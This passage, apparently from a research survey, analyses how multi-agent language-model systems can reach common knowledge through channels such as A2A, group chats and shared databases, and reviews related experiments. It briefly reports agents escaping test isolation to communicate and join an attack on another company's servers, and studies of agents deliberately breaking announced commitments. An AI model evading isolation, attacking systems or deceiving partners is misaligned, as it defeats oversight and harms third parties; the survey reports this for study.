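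The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires servers to show each client only the tasks that client is allowed to access. Suppose A is a server, and B, C and D are clients that each have their own task with A. A has to send its alert as three separate updates, and B cannot tell from its task that C and D exist. This is the earlier case of three private alerts.

A client can receive updates by asking for them repeatedly, keeping a connection open, or registering a web address for the server to call. Ghumare explains that if a call fails, the server should try again after a pause, and the client should expect duplicates. Because retrying is only a recommendation, a client that receives no call cannot conclude that there was no update.

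*What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* specifies that all connections following the same task receive the same events in the same order. If A sent two contradictory instructions, two readers of the task would therefore see them in the same order and could both follow the first. The updates can still arrive at different times.

A2A also records when a task's status last changed. Timestamped common knowledge needs a sending time like this, but it also needs limits on how long delivery can take and how far the agents' clocks can differ.

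### Group chats

Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agent systems, includes a group chat. Microsoft announced in *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) that the toolkit's patterns for connecting agents, including group chat, had reached version 1.0. In a group chat, an orchestrator chooses one agent to speak and sends that agent's response to all the others before choosing the next speaker. The network is therefore a star, with the orchestrator at the center relaying every message to all the agents.

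The order of these steps gives the agents evidence they would not get from separate messages. If B gets a turn after A's alert, the orchestrator must already have sent the alert to C and D as well. B can rely on this without hearing from either of them, as long as the software works as documented.

B also has to know how the chat works and who is in it. The orchestrator has a list of participants, but in Microsoft's sample code the agents' instructions do not mention the other participants. The chat history may not show B every participant, because an agent that has not spoken yet does not appear in it. Designers can solve this by putting the list of participants and the rules of the chat into every agent's instructions.

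Some products place agents in channels that people also use. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) mentions Slack Code, which brings agents such as Claude, Devin and GitHub Copilot into channels where a whole team works. Such a channel is close to a public message board, but an agent with access to it may not have read the latest post.

### Databases and folders

Large teams of agents often share information through storage. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2026) describes a team of one lead and 999 helpers that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent worked on its own virtual machine. They claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in one Postgres database, and combined their proofs through Git, a system for managing versions of files.

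If A saved an alert in such a database, the other 999 agents could all read it at once. But each agent would learn of the alert only after running a search that covered it. The database is therefore not the kind of shared memory that makes all knowledge common.

The database provides something close to a shared clock, because any agent that can query a Postgres database can get the time from it. The time it returns is out of date by at most the duration of the query. The helpers in the team that Zhang and colleagues describe would have had to get the time this way, because the 19 automatic reminders of how much time remained went only to the lead.

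Requiring every agent to read everything would take a lot of compute. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) points out that early designs for shared "blackboards" assumed reading took almost no compute, whereas reading is a limiting factor for language models. Suppose 1,000 agents each write one 100-token note per hour (a token is a word or part of one). If every agent reads every note, the team reads about 100 million tokens an hour. A separate list for safety alerts would be far shorter.

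Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 agents in Minecraft had a directory of agents, direct messages and a shared folder. They sent about 5,900 messages in three hours. One agent, Ada, put a plan for the colony in the folder. Every agent could open it, but Ada could not tell from putting it there who had read it.

An alert such as "Version 4.1.2 is unsafe" suits a shared log well because it only adds information. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5*, explains this with the CALM theorem from distributed computing, which states that a program can reach consistent results without coordination if and only if it never withdraws facts. An entry such as "The current key is number 7" is harder to handle because it replaces an older entry that some agents may still be using.

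Agents may share a store without knowing it. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a store that their prompts presented as private scratch space. Two of the agents each held half of the information for a calculation, and they succeeded together only by using the store. An agent that believes a store is private cannot infer that anyone else will read an alert it writes there. A channel that makes alerts common knowledge can do the same for other facts, including ones that designers wanted to keep separate, so Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend separating and logging shared storage.

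### How the channels compare

The upper rows of this table summarize how the channels work. The last three rows apply the theorems from the earlier sections to show what kind of common knowledge an alert can create.

| | Lead and workers (*CoAct-1*) | Direct messages (Claude Code teams) | A2A task updates | Group chat (Microsoft) | Shared database (1,000-agent team) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is on the channel? | The lead and one worker | Two agents, who can look up the rest of the team | One client and one server | All participants, but they may not know who the others are | One lead and 999 helpers |
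| Is delivery certain and on time? | Only if the lead passes the alert on | No, although the sender learns if writing to the inbox fails | No, retries are only recommended | It comes before the next turn, but turns can take any length of time | The entry is available once saved, but agents may read it late or never |
| How does the alert enter the context? | In a report or a new assignment | Automatically | The client asks for it or its software receives it | Automatically, before the agent's next turn | Only if the agent looks |
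| Is there a shared clock? | No | No | No, only a time from the server | No, but all agents see the same order of turns | The database can tell the time |
| Does the alert survive when the context gets shorter? | Not in a worker after its subtask | No guarantee | The server may leave out older messages | The orchestrator supplies the full history | Yes, but the agent has to look again |
| Strict common knowledge | No | No | No | Only if time counts in whole turns | No |
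| Common knowledge within a time window or at a clock reading | Only with added deadlines | Only with added deadlines | Only with added deadlines | At each agent's next turn, if everyone is certain to get one | Only if everyone has to check at set times |
| Common belief with high probability | If the lead reliably passes alerts on | If messages are rarely late | If updates are rarely late and clients know of each other | If everyone is very likely to get another turn | If agents rarely miss an alert when they check |

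### A's alert in a team with a lead

Suppose B is the lead of a Claude Code team, and A, C and D are its teammates. They use B to pass on the alert:

1. A finds the tampering and messages B. Claude Code confirms that the message is in B's inbox.
2. B reads it. B now knows p, but A does not know that B does.
3. B messages C and D separately, and both read the alert. All four now know p. C cannot tell whether D has read the alert, or whether B has even written to D.
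4. C and D stop installing the package and tell B. B now knows that everyone knows p, and can roll back the package.
5. B tells A, C and D that everyone knows. Once they have all read this, everyone knows that everyone knows p (E^2 p). But C does not know whether D has read B's latest message, so E^3 p fails.

These steps take eight messages. Each further level takes six more, three to confirm the last message to B and three for B's next one. The ordered clean-up needs only the first four steps, because only B has to know what the others have done.

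For the credential switch, B could instead send A, C and D a switch time ten minutes ahead. Suppose the team's records show that 99.9% of messages enter the recipient's context within ten minutes, and that delays are independent. Then the probability that all three messages arrive in time is about 99.7%, which is enough for common 0.997-belief if everyone knows these figures and the plan. A switch that must never fail would need a stronger guarantee. The true probability may also be lower, because long test runs could keep several agents busy at once.

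### A's alert in a group chat

In a group chat that gives A, B, C and D turns in that order, the same alert takes a single message:

1. A posts the alert in turn 1, and the orchestrator sends it to the other three.
2. B reads it in turn 2. B knows that C and D will have it when their next turns begin.
3. C reads it in turn 3 and D in turn 4. Each can reason about the others as B did.

If all four agents know the rules and the list of participants, the alert is timestamped common knowledge, with "my next turn" as the clock reading. In a simpler model that counts time only in whole turns, the alert enters all four records in the same step, so in that model the chat meets Apt and colleagues' condition for strict common knowledge. The simpler model is good enough as long as no agent has to act during another agent's turn.

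The argument fails if the chat might end too soon. Microsoft's sample code stops a chat after five turns. If A finds the tampering during turn 2, it has to wait until turn 5 to post the alert, and the chat ends before any other agent gets a turn to read it. The framework also lets a language model choose the speakers, in which case B cannot be certain that D will ever get a turn.

Agents that speak one at a time cannot switch credentials at the same instant during their turns. They could each schedule the switch for a time that A gives in the alert, but that time must come after B, C and D have had their turns. Letting the orchestrator's code switch all four keys after turn 4 is simpler, because then only the orchestrator has to know that all four agents are ready.

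### Instructions that everyone has

Agents can have the same plan before any of them sends a message. Every Claude Code teammate starts by loading the project's CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions. Suppose the file includes an instruction to switch credentials at the time given in an alert. If B and C have both loaded it, they have the same plan, but B may not know that C has it.

Adding the sentence "Every agent on this team has exactly this text" can solve this. If the sentence is true and the agents have good reason to rely on it, B knows that C has the text. C's text includes the same sentence, so B also knows that C knows that D has the text, and so on. The sentence works like the fixed-point definition of common knowledge.

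A sentence in CLAUDE.md stating that everyone has the same text can be false without anyone noticing. If someone edits the file after B has started but before C does, B and C have different versions, both containing that sentence. Settings can cause differences too. Before version 2.1.281, teammates in separate terminal panes loaded all their settings sources even if the lead had loaded only some.

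An alert could also reach an agent that does not have the plan yet. Anthropic explains that Claude sessions connected to Slack, a workplace chat service, start without a copy of the project's files, so the project's instructions take effect only after Claude has downloaded them.

Teammates also do not inherit the lead's conversation. If a user tells the lead about a new emergency plan, the teammates do not learn of it unless the lead passes it on. The lead writes a separate starting prompt for each teammate, and B cannot tell from its own prompt what C's contains.

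Shared instructions can contain the plan but not A's discovery, which comes later. A could ask other sessions to add the alert to CLAUDE.md, but Anthropic instructs Claude not to change this file just because another session asked.

A shared list can also help agents choose a coordinator. In Y Combinator's Minecraft experiment, the agents formed a hierarchy based on the order of the directory, and Ada became the leader because her name came first. A safety plan could likewise let the first working agent on the list set the time of the credential switch.

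### When an agent forgets the alert

Language models can process only a limited amount of text at a time. When a conversation gets too long, Claude Code can replace the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. Anthropic's account of agent teams does not guarantee that the summary will keep any particular message.

If C forgets an alert, the group loses any common knowledge of p that it had. Even if C remembers the alert, the group lacks common knowledge of p if B cannot rule out that C has forgotten it, because B then does not know that C knows p.

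The effect on common belief depends on how often agents forget and how many there are. If each agent has an independent 2% chance of losing an alert during compaction, an agent that still has the alert can be about 94% sure that its three teammates all do. With 20 teammates, it could be only 67% sure, barely more than the two-thirds that the credential switch required with the earlier payoffs.

Storing a copy elsewhere helps only if the agent sees it again. In the group chat, the orchestrator supplies the full history before each turn. If the alert is in a database, an agent that has forgotten it may have no reason to search for it. In A2A, a client can request a task's earlier messages, but the server may return fewer than requested. If ordinary code stores the switch time and makes the switch, the switch does not depend on the agent's memory.

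### Commitments before shared actions

Some designs make agents coordinate before they do anything that affects the others. In *CoAct*, a different system from *CoAct-1*, agents can freely use tools that change nothing, such as a search, but they must choose together any action that changes something shared or visible to outsiders. They also write short messages relevant to their decisions to a shared memory.

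The paper tested this design on mathematical reasoning, web research, financial analysis and tasks in which agents assist a user and change stored data. The design did better than a single agent, several agents working in parallel without communicating, and a team with unstructured communication. It also used communication more efficiently than free discussion did. Adding agents or using a more capable model did not always improve performance.

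These results measure success at the tasks, not what the agents knew about each other. A joint choice could still help with the credential switch, because no agent may proceed until all have answered. If one program then switches all four keys, only that program has to know that everyone agreed. If each agent switches its own key, the agents also have to know when the choice became final. The message announcing this could be lost or late like any other, so the original problem returns. A joint choice also stops the whole team if one agent never answers.

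*GenCoord* (2026) has agents commit to a planned sequence of skills before they act in a simulated or physical environment. Afterwards, the system checks whether they followed the sequence and whether this completed the task. Such a check would detect that B had switched credentials alone, but only after the service had failed.

A much simpler step already helps with some tasks. Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that placed a group food order for different users. Preventing agents from ordering until they had read their messages fixed more failed orders than running the same tasks again. The rule ensures that B reads the messages it has received before it acts, but B still does not know whether another message is on its way or whether C has read the same ones.

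### Do feedback rounds help?

Teams often let agents comment on each other's work over several rounds, which might be expected to bring them closer to common knowledge. In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, Banu (2026) presents epistemic topology, a way to study such questions by working out what agents know from a wiring diagram of whose output each can observe. Banu also cites Halpern and Moses's proof that common knowledge is unattainable in asynchronous systems, where message delivery has no time limit.

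Under that result, feedback can add levels of "everyone knows" but cannot produce common knowledge, which requires infinitely many. In the team with B as lead, the first two levels took eight messages and each further level took six more, so a hundred levels would take 596. If every reply might change what an agent does, more rounds may not even make the agents more willing to act, as in the electronic mail game.

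Rounds create common knowledge if they are synchronized, meaning that every message of one round arrives before the next begins and all agents know which round it is. On the line A–B–C–D, if each agent must pass on everything it knows in every round and nothing fails, A's discovery becomes common knowledge after three rounds. If every pair has a link, one round is enough.

No agent has to reply to the alert in either case. The rounds work because their boundaries serve as both a deadline and a shared clock. The wiring diagram alone cannot show whether feedback will lead to common knowledge, because the same diagram can describe a team with synchronized rounds and a team whose messages take any length of time to arrive.

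## Experiments on language-model agents with limited and shared channels

Even when common knowledge follows from the agents' records, a language model may fail to work out what the other agents know, or may work it out but not act on it. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to both problems, though none measures common knowledge itself.

### Nested beliefs in single models

Researchers usually test nested belief with stories in which the characters see some events and miss others. A first-order question asks where Amy thinks the cake is, and a fourth-order question asks where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks it is. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that deeply nested questions can be much easier than they look. If all four characters watched someone move the cake and saw each other watching, the answer is where the cake went.

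You et al. therefore count the events that a question depends on. For each part of the question ("Amy thinks", "Amy thinks Ben thinks" and so on), they find the latest event that settles the answer. The number of different events is the question's effective order. Suppose A and B both read on a shared channel that version 5 of the package is the last clean one, and A later learns privately that it is version 4. A now thinks the answer is 4 but thinks that B thinks it is 5. Two events settle these beliefs, so the effective order is 2. If the correction had also gone to the shared channel, a single event would have settled both.

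By this measure, older benchmarks are shallower than their labels. Among the most deeply nested questions in each, only 36.2% in ToMi, 6.6% in ExploreToM and 2.5% in Hi-ToM need a separate event for every level. In a new benchmark, HopToM, 1,000 questions all meet this condition. Models that had to answer directly, without a prompt to reason step by step, gave the following percentages of correct answers:

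| Model | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Average | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |

Wrong answers often matched the evidence for a less deeply nested question. Even with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-6 Sol got only 42% of the fourth-order questions and 44% of the fifth-order ones right in the half of the benchmark written as narratives. People in a small pilot answered about 9% correctly at the two highest orders, though they could not reread the stories.

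These scores matter most for agents that communicate in pairs, because each level of their nested knowledge may depend on a different message. On a shared channel, one message establishes every level at once. The shortcut that You and colleagues had to remove from their questions is what makes a public announcement useful. However, not every model uses it. GPT-6 Sol did somewhat better on fourth-order control questions, which allowed shortcuts, than on those that did not, but the other three models in the table did poorly on both kinds.

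Ordinary code can do much of the reasoning. In HopTrace, the model translates the story once into a list of who saw what and who knew about it, and a program answers the questions from that list. This raised GPT-6 Sol's score to 76% on fourth-order questions and 90% on fifth-order questions. A team of agents could likewise use a program to track who has received which alert.

### Acting on what a partner knows

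Models may answer questions about knowledge correctly and still not use the answers. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested this with a game in which the same model plays both players. Each player has a profession. Both see the same four words and must choose the same one without communicating. One word suits the first player's profession, one suits the second's, one is loosely related to both, and one is a common word that suits neither. For a baker and a gardener, the words might be "oven", "spade", "herbs" and "time".

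The best choice depends on who knows what:

- If each knows the other's profession, both should choose the word related to both.
- If only the first player knows the other's profession, both should choose the second player's word, because the second player has no way to identify the first player's word or the shared one.
- If neither knows the other's profession, both should choose the neutral word.

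The prompts tell each player which of these cases applies and that their partner also knows this. Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated as expected in nearly every game of the first two kinds. Most of the other 13 models did so in only about 20–30% of the games in which one player knew more, usually because that player did not account for what the other didn't know. When neither player knew the other's profession, most models succeeded in 10–30% of games if the prompt told them to think about their partner's knowledge. Without that instruction, most models almost never succeeded, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled.

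A common error was to treat private knowledge as if the partner shared it. An agent that did this with a private alert might switch credentials alone. The results are less informative about other frontier models, since the other models tested were small or medium-sized.

Rocca and colleagues told the players what their partner knew. Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, also tested whether models can work this out without being told. They used a game based on *Dixit*, in which a storyteller secretly picks a picture and gives a clue to it. The storyteller scores only if some but not all of the other players identify the picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had the same set of stories in their contexts and the other players did not, so an allusion to one of these stories could work as a clue that only the partner would understand.

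When the researchers told the two models that they shared the stories, the models' reasoning showed awareness of this at rates of 96% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 91% for GPT-5. When the models had to infer it from the previous three rounds, the rates were 5% and 10%. GPT-5 used the stories in 20% of its clues when it had to infer that they were shared, compared with 93% when it was told, and its average score as storyteller was 1.2 instead of 4.8.

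Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, used the stories in 83% of its clues even when it wasn't told they were shared, and it scored slightly higher than before. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the stories influenced its clues without the model recognizing why they were useful. Two agents can therefore communicate through shared context even if neither has realized that they share it. A model's written reasoning may omit things it took into account, so the awareness figures are not exact. But both models are from 2025, and the gap between 96% and 5% is large enough that designers should tell agents who else has a message instead of leaving them to infer it.

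### Groups that must reach the same answer

*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) placed 4, 8 or 16 copies of a model in a network where each could write only to its neighbours. The agents exchange messages in synchronized rounds and decide for themselves what to send. For tasks that involve the whole network, they get one more round than information needs to cross it twice. In that time, any agent's starting information would become common knowledge if every agent had to pass on all it knew, as in the earlier example of the line A–B–C–D.

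In the consensus task, all agents must finish with the same value, 0 or 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved every instance, while Llama 4 Scout solved 67%. In the leader election task, exactly one agent must answer that it is the leader. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved every instance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 96% and Llama 4 Scout 38%. Larger networks were much harder. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the only model tested on up to 100 agents, solved almost nothing with 100 agents. All these models are more than a year old, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

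Neither task requires common knowledge. If every copy of a model tends to choose 1, the group passes the consensus task without sending a message. A group can pass the leader election even if most members don't know who the leader is, because each member only has to say whether it is the leader. B needs assurance about D before the credential switch, and a matching result doesn't provide it, just as it doesn't when agents' estimates happen to agree.

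In the transcripts, some agents settled on a strategy too late to carry it out, and others followed a strategy that they never mentioned to their neighbours. A theorem in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) explains why unmentioned strategies matter. It concerns two agents who must agree on 0 or 1 and already have common knowledge of both starting values. Without further communication, one agent's choice can become common knowledge between them only if the strategy behind it is also common knowledge.

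#### Broadcast against private messages

*SILO-BENCH* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared broadcast, point-to-point messages and shared files as ways for agents to communicate. Each of 2 to 100 agents holds part of the data for a problem, such as finding the largest number or sorting a list, and all must submit the complete answer. Whatever an agent sends or writes in one round becomes available to its recipients at the start of the next.

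Like the group chat, the broadcast mode meets the condition of Apt and colleagues for common knowledge if time counts only in whole rounds. Yet it was the best mode for only one of the three models. The table gives the percentage of agents that submitted the correct answer:

| Model | Broadcast | Point-to-point | Shared files |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 40.4 | 38.9 | 31.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.4 | 20.3 | 16.0 |
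| Qwen3-Next-80B | 4.5 | 10.5 | 9.5 |

This is not evidence that common knowledge is useless, because an agent that correctly collects and combines the data, as the task requires, has the right answer whatever it knows about the others. A broadcast also gives every agent more text to read, much of which it may not need. All three models did worse with shared files than with point-to-point messages. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to difficulty in reasoning about shared information, since the files carried about as much information as broadcasts did.

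They also classified what went wrong in about 300 runs. Agents submitted an answer too early in 37% of the runs, gave conflicting answers in 30%, and had all the data but calculated wrongly in 29%. Some runs had several of these problems. One agent submitted its answer after contacting only 28 of the 100 agents. In another run with 100 agents, 86 agreed on an answer and the other 14 were split among 11 different ones. Agreement among 86 agents might be enough for a boycott, but a credential switch that requires every agent would fail.

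### Messages that arrive but have little effect

An alert may reach an agent and still not change what it does. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, distinguish the messages an agent is exposed to from those that influence it. In their model, the weight that agent i gives to source j is

w_ij = s_ij^(1/β) / Σ_k s_ik^(1/β)

where s_ij combines how much i has heard from j with j's standing in the network, and β is the width of i's attention. Suppose three sources have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If β is 1, their weights equal their scores. If β is 10, the weights are almost equal, at about 35%, 33% and 32%. If β is 0.1, the top source gets more than 99%.

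In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, 24 copies of Qwen2.5-7B each held a different clue to a problem, and an agent in a prominent position was confident but wrong. Widening the agents' attention raised the group's accuracy by 64 percentage points. In the deduction game Werewolf, with 16 agents, the gain was 61 points. Liu and colleagues also tried a correction that lowers a source's weight when it takes up too much of the group's attention. With narrow attention, this raised accuracy on the clue problem from 10% to 61% over several rounds.

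The researchers limited what each agent read by showing it only the sources that made up 90% of its weights. The experiments therefore show the effects of selective reading but do not measure how selectively agents read when left alone. Many real systems also filter or shorten what reaches a model, however. If such a filter favours prominent agents, an alert from a little-known agent A may never enter B's context, even though A addressed it to everyone. An agent C that knows about the filter cannot count on B having seen the alert.

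#### Sending the wrong evidence, or misreading the right evidence

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) distinguishes three possible failures: a type of message may be unable to carry the necessary information, the sender may choose the wrong facts, or the recipient may misuse the right ones.

Their example of the first concerns an order for a connector. One agent knows which of two types the customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. Each can say only that there is a 50% chance of a match, so exchanging these probabilities tells them nothing new, whereas exchanging the types shows whether they match. The same applies to the two agents who each held one of a package's checksums. In tests with 60 orders, each involving several such requirements, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer for 44, while forwarding the underlying facts did so for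 all 60.

To test selection, Chu and Shen gave one agent a table and told another which entry mattered. Their messages could total only 64 tokens. When the second agent asked for the entry first, two Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly. When the agent with the table had to send whatever fitted without knowing the question, they answered 74 correctly. This benefit depends on the second agent asking, and a smaller model, Gemma, left out the question in 32 of 50 exchanges.

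Recipients made errors even with complete information. Qwen3.5-27B received a full compressed table of 1,024 entries but read the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases. With more room to reason, it got all 25 right.

Common belief that an alert has arrived can therefore be higher than common belief that everyone has understood it. If each recipient independently had a 12% chance of misreading an alert, as in those 25 cases, an agent could be only about 68% sure that three others had all read it correctly. That is just above the two-thirds needed for the credential switch with the earlier payoffs. A short alert in plain words should be much easier to read than a compressed table, which is a good reason to write alerts that way.

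### Sharing that nobody asked for

The agents in these group studies knew they were part of a team. Two studies from November 2026 examine what happens when nobody asks agents to communicate. In one, by Abrahamsson and colleagues, two agents each had half of a calculation and could combine their results through a supposedly private store. The researchers built the experiment twice, independently, and tested nine models.

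With GPT-6 Astra, both agents found the joint answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version and 47 of 50 in the other, but never when the store really was private. The result also depended on the instruction "check your workspace again before submitting". Without it, the number of runs in which any agent read another's entry fell from 50 to 1 in both versions. The agents still looked at the store at the start, when it was empty, but none looked again after its partner had written something.

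Other models failed for a different reason. Agents running Claude Sonnet 5 rarely wrote down their intermediate results, so their partners usually had nothing to find. When Abrahamsson and colleagues put the missing numbers in the store beforehand, these agents reached the joint answer in 48 of 50 runs in one version and all 50 in the other. Across the main experiments, agents who saw another agent's entry listed read one in 493 of 501 runs.

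A shared store can therefore fail to spread an alert if no one writes it or if the other agents don't check the store afterward. A rule that makes every agent check at set times addresses the second problem.

The agents could do all of this without knowing anything about each other. Entries in the store did not include an author's name, so an agent could use its partner's number without realizing it had a partner. In one run, two agents with unrelated tasks saved their results under the same name, and the second result replaced the first. The first agent read the new value and concluded that "the cached 77 is incorrect", apparently mistaking the other agent's answer for an error in its own notes. Abrahamsson and colleagues did not measure whether any agent wrote an entry for another to read.

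#### A message board for 13 models

The other November study, *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026), examined when agents begin to communicate without being instructed to. It was a response to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during tests at OpenAI found a way to exchange messages, and many of them took part in an attack on another company's servers.

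In one experiment, five copies of a model were each given eight hidden mathematical functions. Each agent could observe a function at only a few points and was scored only on its own predictions. The prompt mentioned a shared message board but did not mention other agents or tell anyone to use the board. In the main comparison, all five agents unknowingly had the same eight functions, and each agent could observe each function eight times.

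GPT-6 Astra agents posted about 35 messages per run, Gemini 4 Argon about 29 and GPT-6.1 Sol about 28. Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash posted about five, while GPT-6 Luna and Claude 5.5 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus posted none. Only the three most active models gained much from the board. Argon's average score rose from 0.63 to 0.94 out of 1, and the other two gained about 0.1 each.

Argon's agents organized themselves earlier than Astra's. In one run, an Argon agent asked the others to "please HOLD your queries" until it had some first results. They waited, then divided up the remaining observations. Astra's agents mostly shared their data after they had used up nearly all their own observations. Argon's approach depends on the other agents' cooperation, as a credential switch does, but a misunderstanding would have wasted only a few observations.

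Posts that every agent could read often went unread. Fable agents usually solved the problem alone and then posted a summary. When they had 16 or 32 observations per function, no other agent opened any of these posts. The share of Sol agents that read others' messages was 46% with four observations per function, 80% with 16 and 46% with 32. Eichhorn and colleagues recorded what agents posted and retrieved, but did not systematically record whether they used what they retrieved. Their data therefore give an upper limit on how many agents learned something from a post, and do not show what agents knew about which posts others had read.

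A further experiment had no message board. The agents' workspace included a shared folder that the instructions did not mention, containing a note from a fictitious agent asking others to share their data. Sol and Astra agents wrote messages there in every run with four or eight observations per function. Luna agents never did, although 149 of 150 found the note. When the folder was empty, no agent tried to communicate.

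Some Fable agents considered the note irrelevant or possibly untrustworthy. That is a sensible reaction to an unexpected request, but it might also lead an agent to ignore a genuine alert in an unfamiliar place, so designers would have to tell agents in advance where alerts appear and who may post them. Every group consisted of copies of one model, which may agree on a format and a plan more easily than a mixed team would.

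### When the same announcement means different things

Teams that mix different models have a further problem, even if every member reads every message. Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *When Agents Lie* (2026), had three frontier models play six games over ten rounds, both in groups running the same model and in mixed groups. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced its intention, and then acted. The agents made their announcements in turn, and the paper reproduces prompts telling each agent that all the other players would see its message before choosing.

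In the mixed groups, some models treated announcements as binding, while others treated them as cheap talk, meaning non-binding statements that don't directly affect payoffs. This mismatch produced payoff differences of up to 5 points. The differences appeared at the start, lasted through all ten rounds, and did not shrink when the model in the minority spoke last.

Agents that broke their announcements had usually planned to do so. In the games with the most deception, more than 90% of the broken announcements contradicted the agent's private plan at the time it made them. The same model could be completely honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another, so an agent's honesty in one task is weak evidence that it will be honest in the next.

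Suppose A posts "I will switch at 12:00" on a shared channel. If everyone is sure to have seen the post, it can be common knowledge that A wrote it, but not that A will switch. B may read the post as a commitment and switch, while C reads it as a suggestion and waits. Some of the games gave agents a reason to mislead each other, which a team with a common goal may not have. But B and C could disagree about what A's post means even if A is honest. Shared instructions defining what such a post commits everyone to would help, provided all the agents follow them.

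### What a direct test would look like

*Who Knows Who Knows?*, a short paper by Song, Hu and colleagues, proposes an experiment on common knowledge itself. It appeared in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). Several agents explore a grid, work out which colour of key opens a door, and must then unlock it at the same time. They communicate through a transcript they can all see. One group chats freely, another is told to state what it believes about the key, and a third must also state what others believe and acknowledge what they know.

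Song and colleagues would count the group as having approximate common knowledge when the agents' beliefs about the key and about each other's beliefs agree, the agents have confirmed each other's knowledge in their messages, and no agent has changed its beliefs for three turns. They expect the third group to do best, but the paper contains no results yet.

Their criteria would not distinguish common knowledge from the second level of mutual knowledge, E^2 p. Four agents with a private link between every pair could meet all three conditions and still lack E^3 p. An instruction to acknowledge others' knowledge will also produce more sentences like "I know that you know", whether or not the agents' choices depend on that knowledge. Because every group uses the same public transcript, the experiment could not show what difference the channel makes.

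Psychologists have already run an experiment that does vary the channel, with people. In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker asked participants to imagine that they were one of two merchants, a butcher and a baker. Each could work alone for a certain profit or try to make hot dogs with the other. Working together could pay more, but only if both chose it. The researchers varied how the merchants learned that it would pay:

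- With private knowledge, the participant had heard the news but did not know whether the partner had.
- With nested knowledge, a messenger also told the participant something about what the partner knew, to one of several depths.
- With common knowledge, a loudspeaker announced the news to everyone.

Participants chose to cooperate most often after the loudspeaker announcement and least often with private knowledge. The messenger conditions fell in between. The researchers concluded that people treat common knowledge as a distinct category and do not have to work through a long series of nested beliefs.

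The credential switch can be adapted to this design, although the version here is not taken from the literature. B and C are two agents whose keys must match. With the earlier payoffs, an agent should switch only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its partner will. An agent that has heard nothing keeps its key. The alert has the same wording in every condition, and only B's information about C changes:

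| Condition | What B knows about C | What a perfect reasoner would do |
|---|---|---|
| Private | There is an even chance that C has had the alert | Keep the old key |
| Nested, one level | C has had the alert, but thinks there is only an even chance that B has | Keep the old key |
| Nested, two levels | C is in the position that B has in the row above | Keep the old key |
| Public | Both received the alert together on a channel whose members and rules they know | Switch, if that is the agreed plan |

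With a private alert, B can be at most 50% sure that C will switch, so B keeps its key. With one level of nesting, C is in the position B was in with the private alert and will keep its key, so B should keep its key too. The same reasoning applies at the next level, as in the electronic mail game. Only the public alert allows both to switch safely.

If agents switched often after a public alert and rarely otherwise, this would be good evidence that they use common knowledge. If they switched steadily more often with each added level of nested knowledge, they would be treating it as general reassurance, which could lead one of them to switch alone. If they behaved the same way in all four conditions, the channel would not be affecting them, even if copies of one model happened to succeed every time.

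Several additions would make the results easier to interpret. Pairing different models would reduce the chance that agents succeed through shared habits. Testers could tell half the agents explicitly what their partner knows and have the others infer it from the channel, since results for these two cases differed so much in the study by Ahuja and colleagues. Testers could also destroy common knowledge by changing one detail of the public condition, for instance by making C a hidden recipient. B would still see the same alert but should no longer switch.

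Puzzles like that of the muddy children offer another test with exact answers. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) describes a program that calculates what each agent should know after every round. It starts with all the situations that fit a public announcement, then removes those that each round of answers rules out. If every agent can see all the others, there is a simple formula. When k agents have a mark and the announcement is that at least q do, the marked agents first know their own status in round

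k − q + 1

For the muddy children, q is 1, so this is round k, as before. If three agents have marks and the announcement is that at least two do, those three should know their status in round 2. The program also handles groups in which some agents cannot see all the others, for which no such formula exists. Testers could therefore change who sees whom and check whether each agent claims to know its status in the right round, too early or too late.
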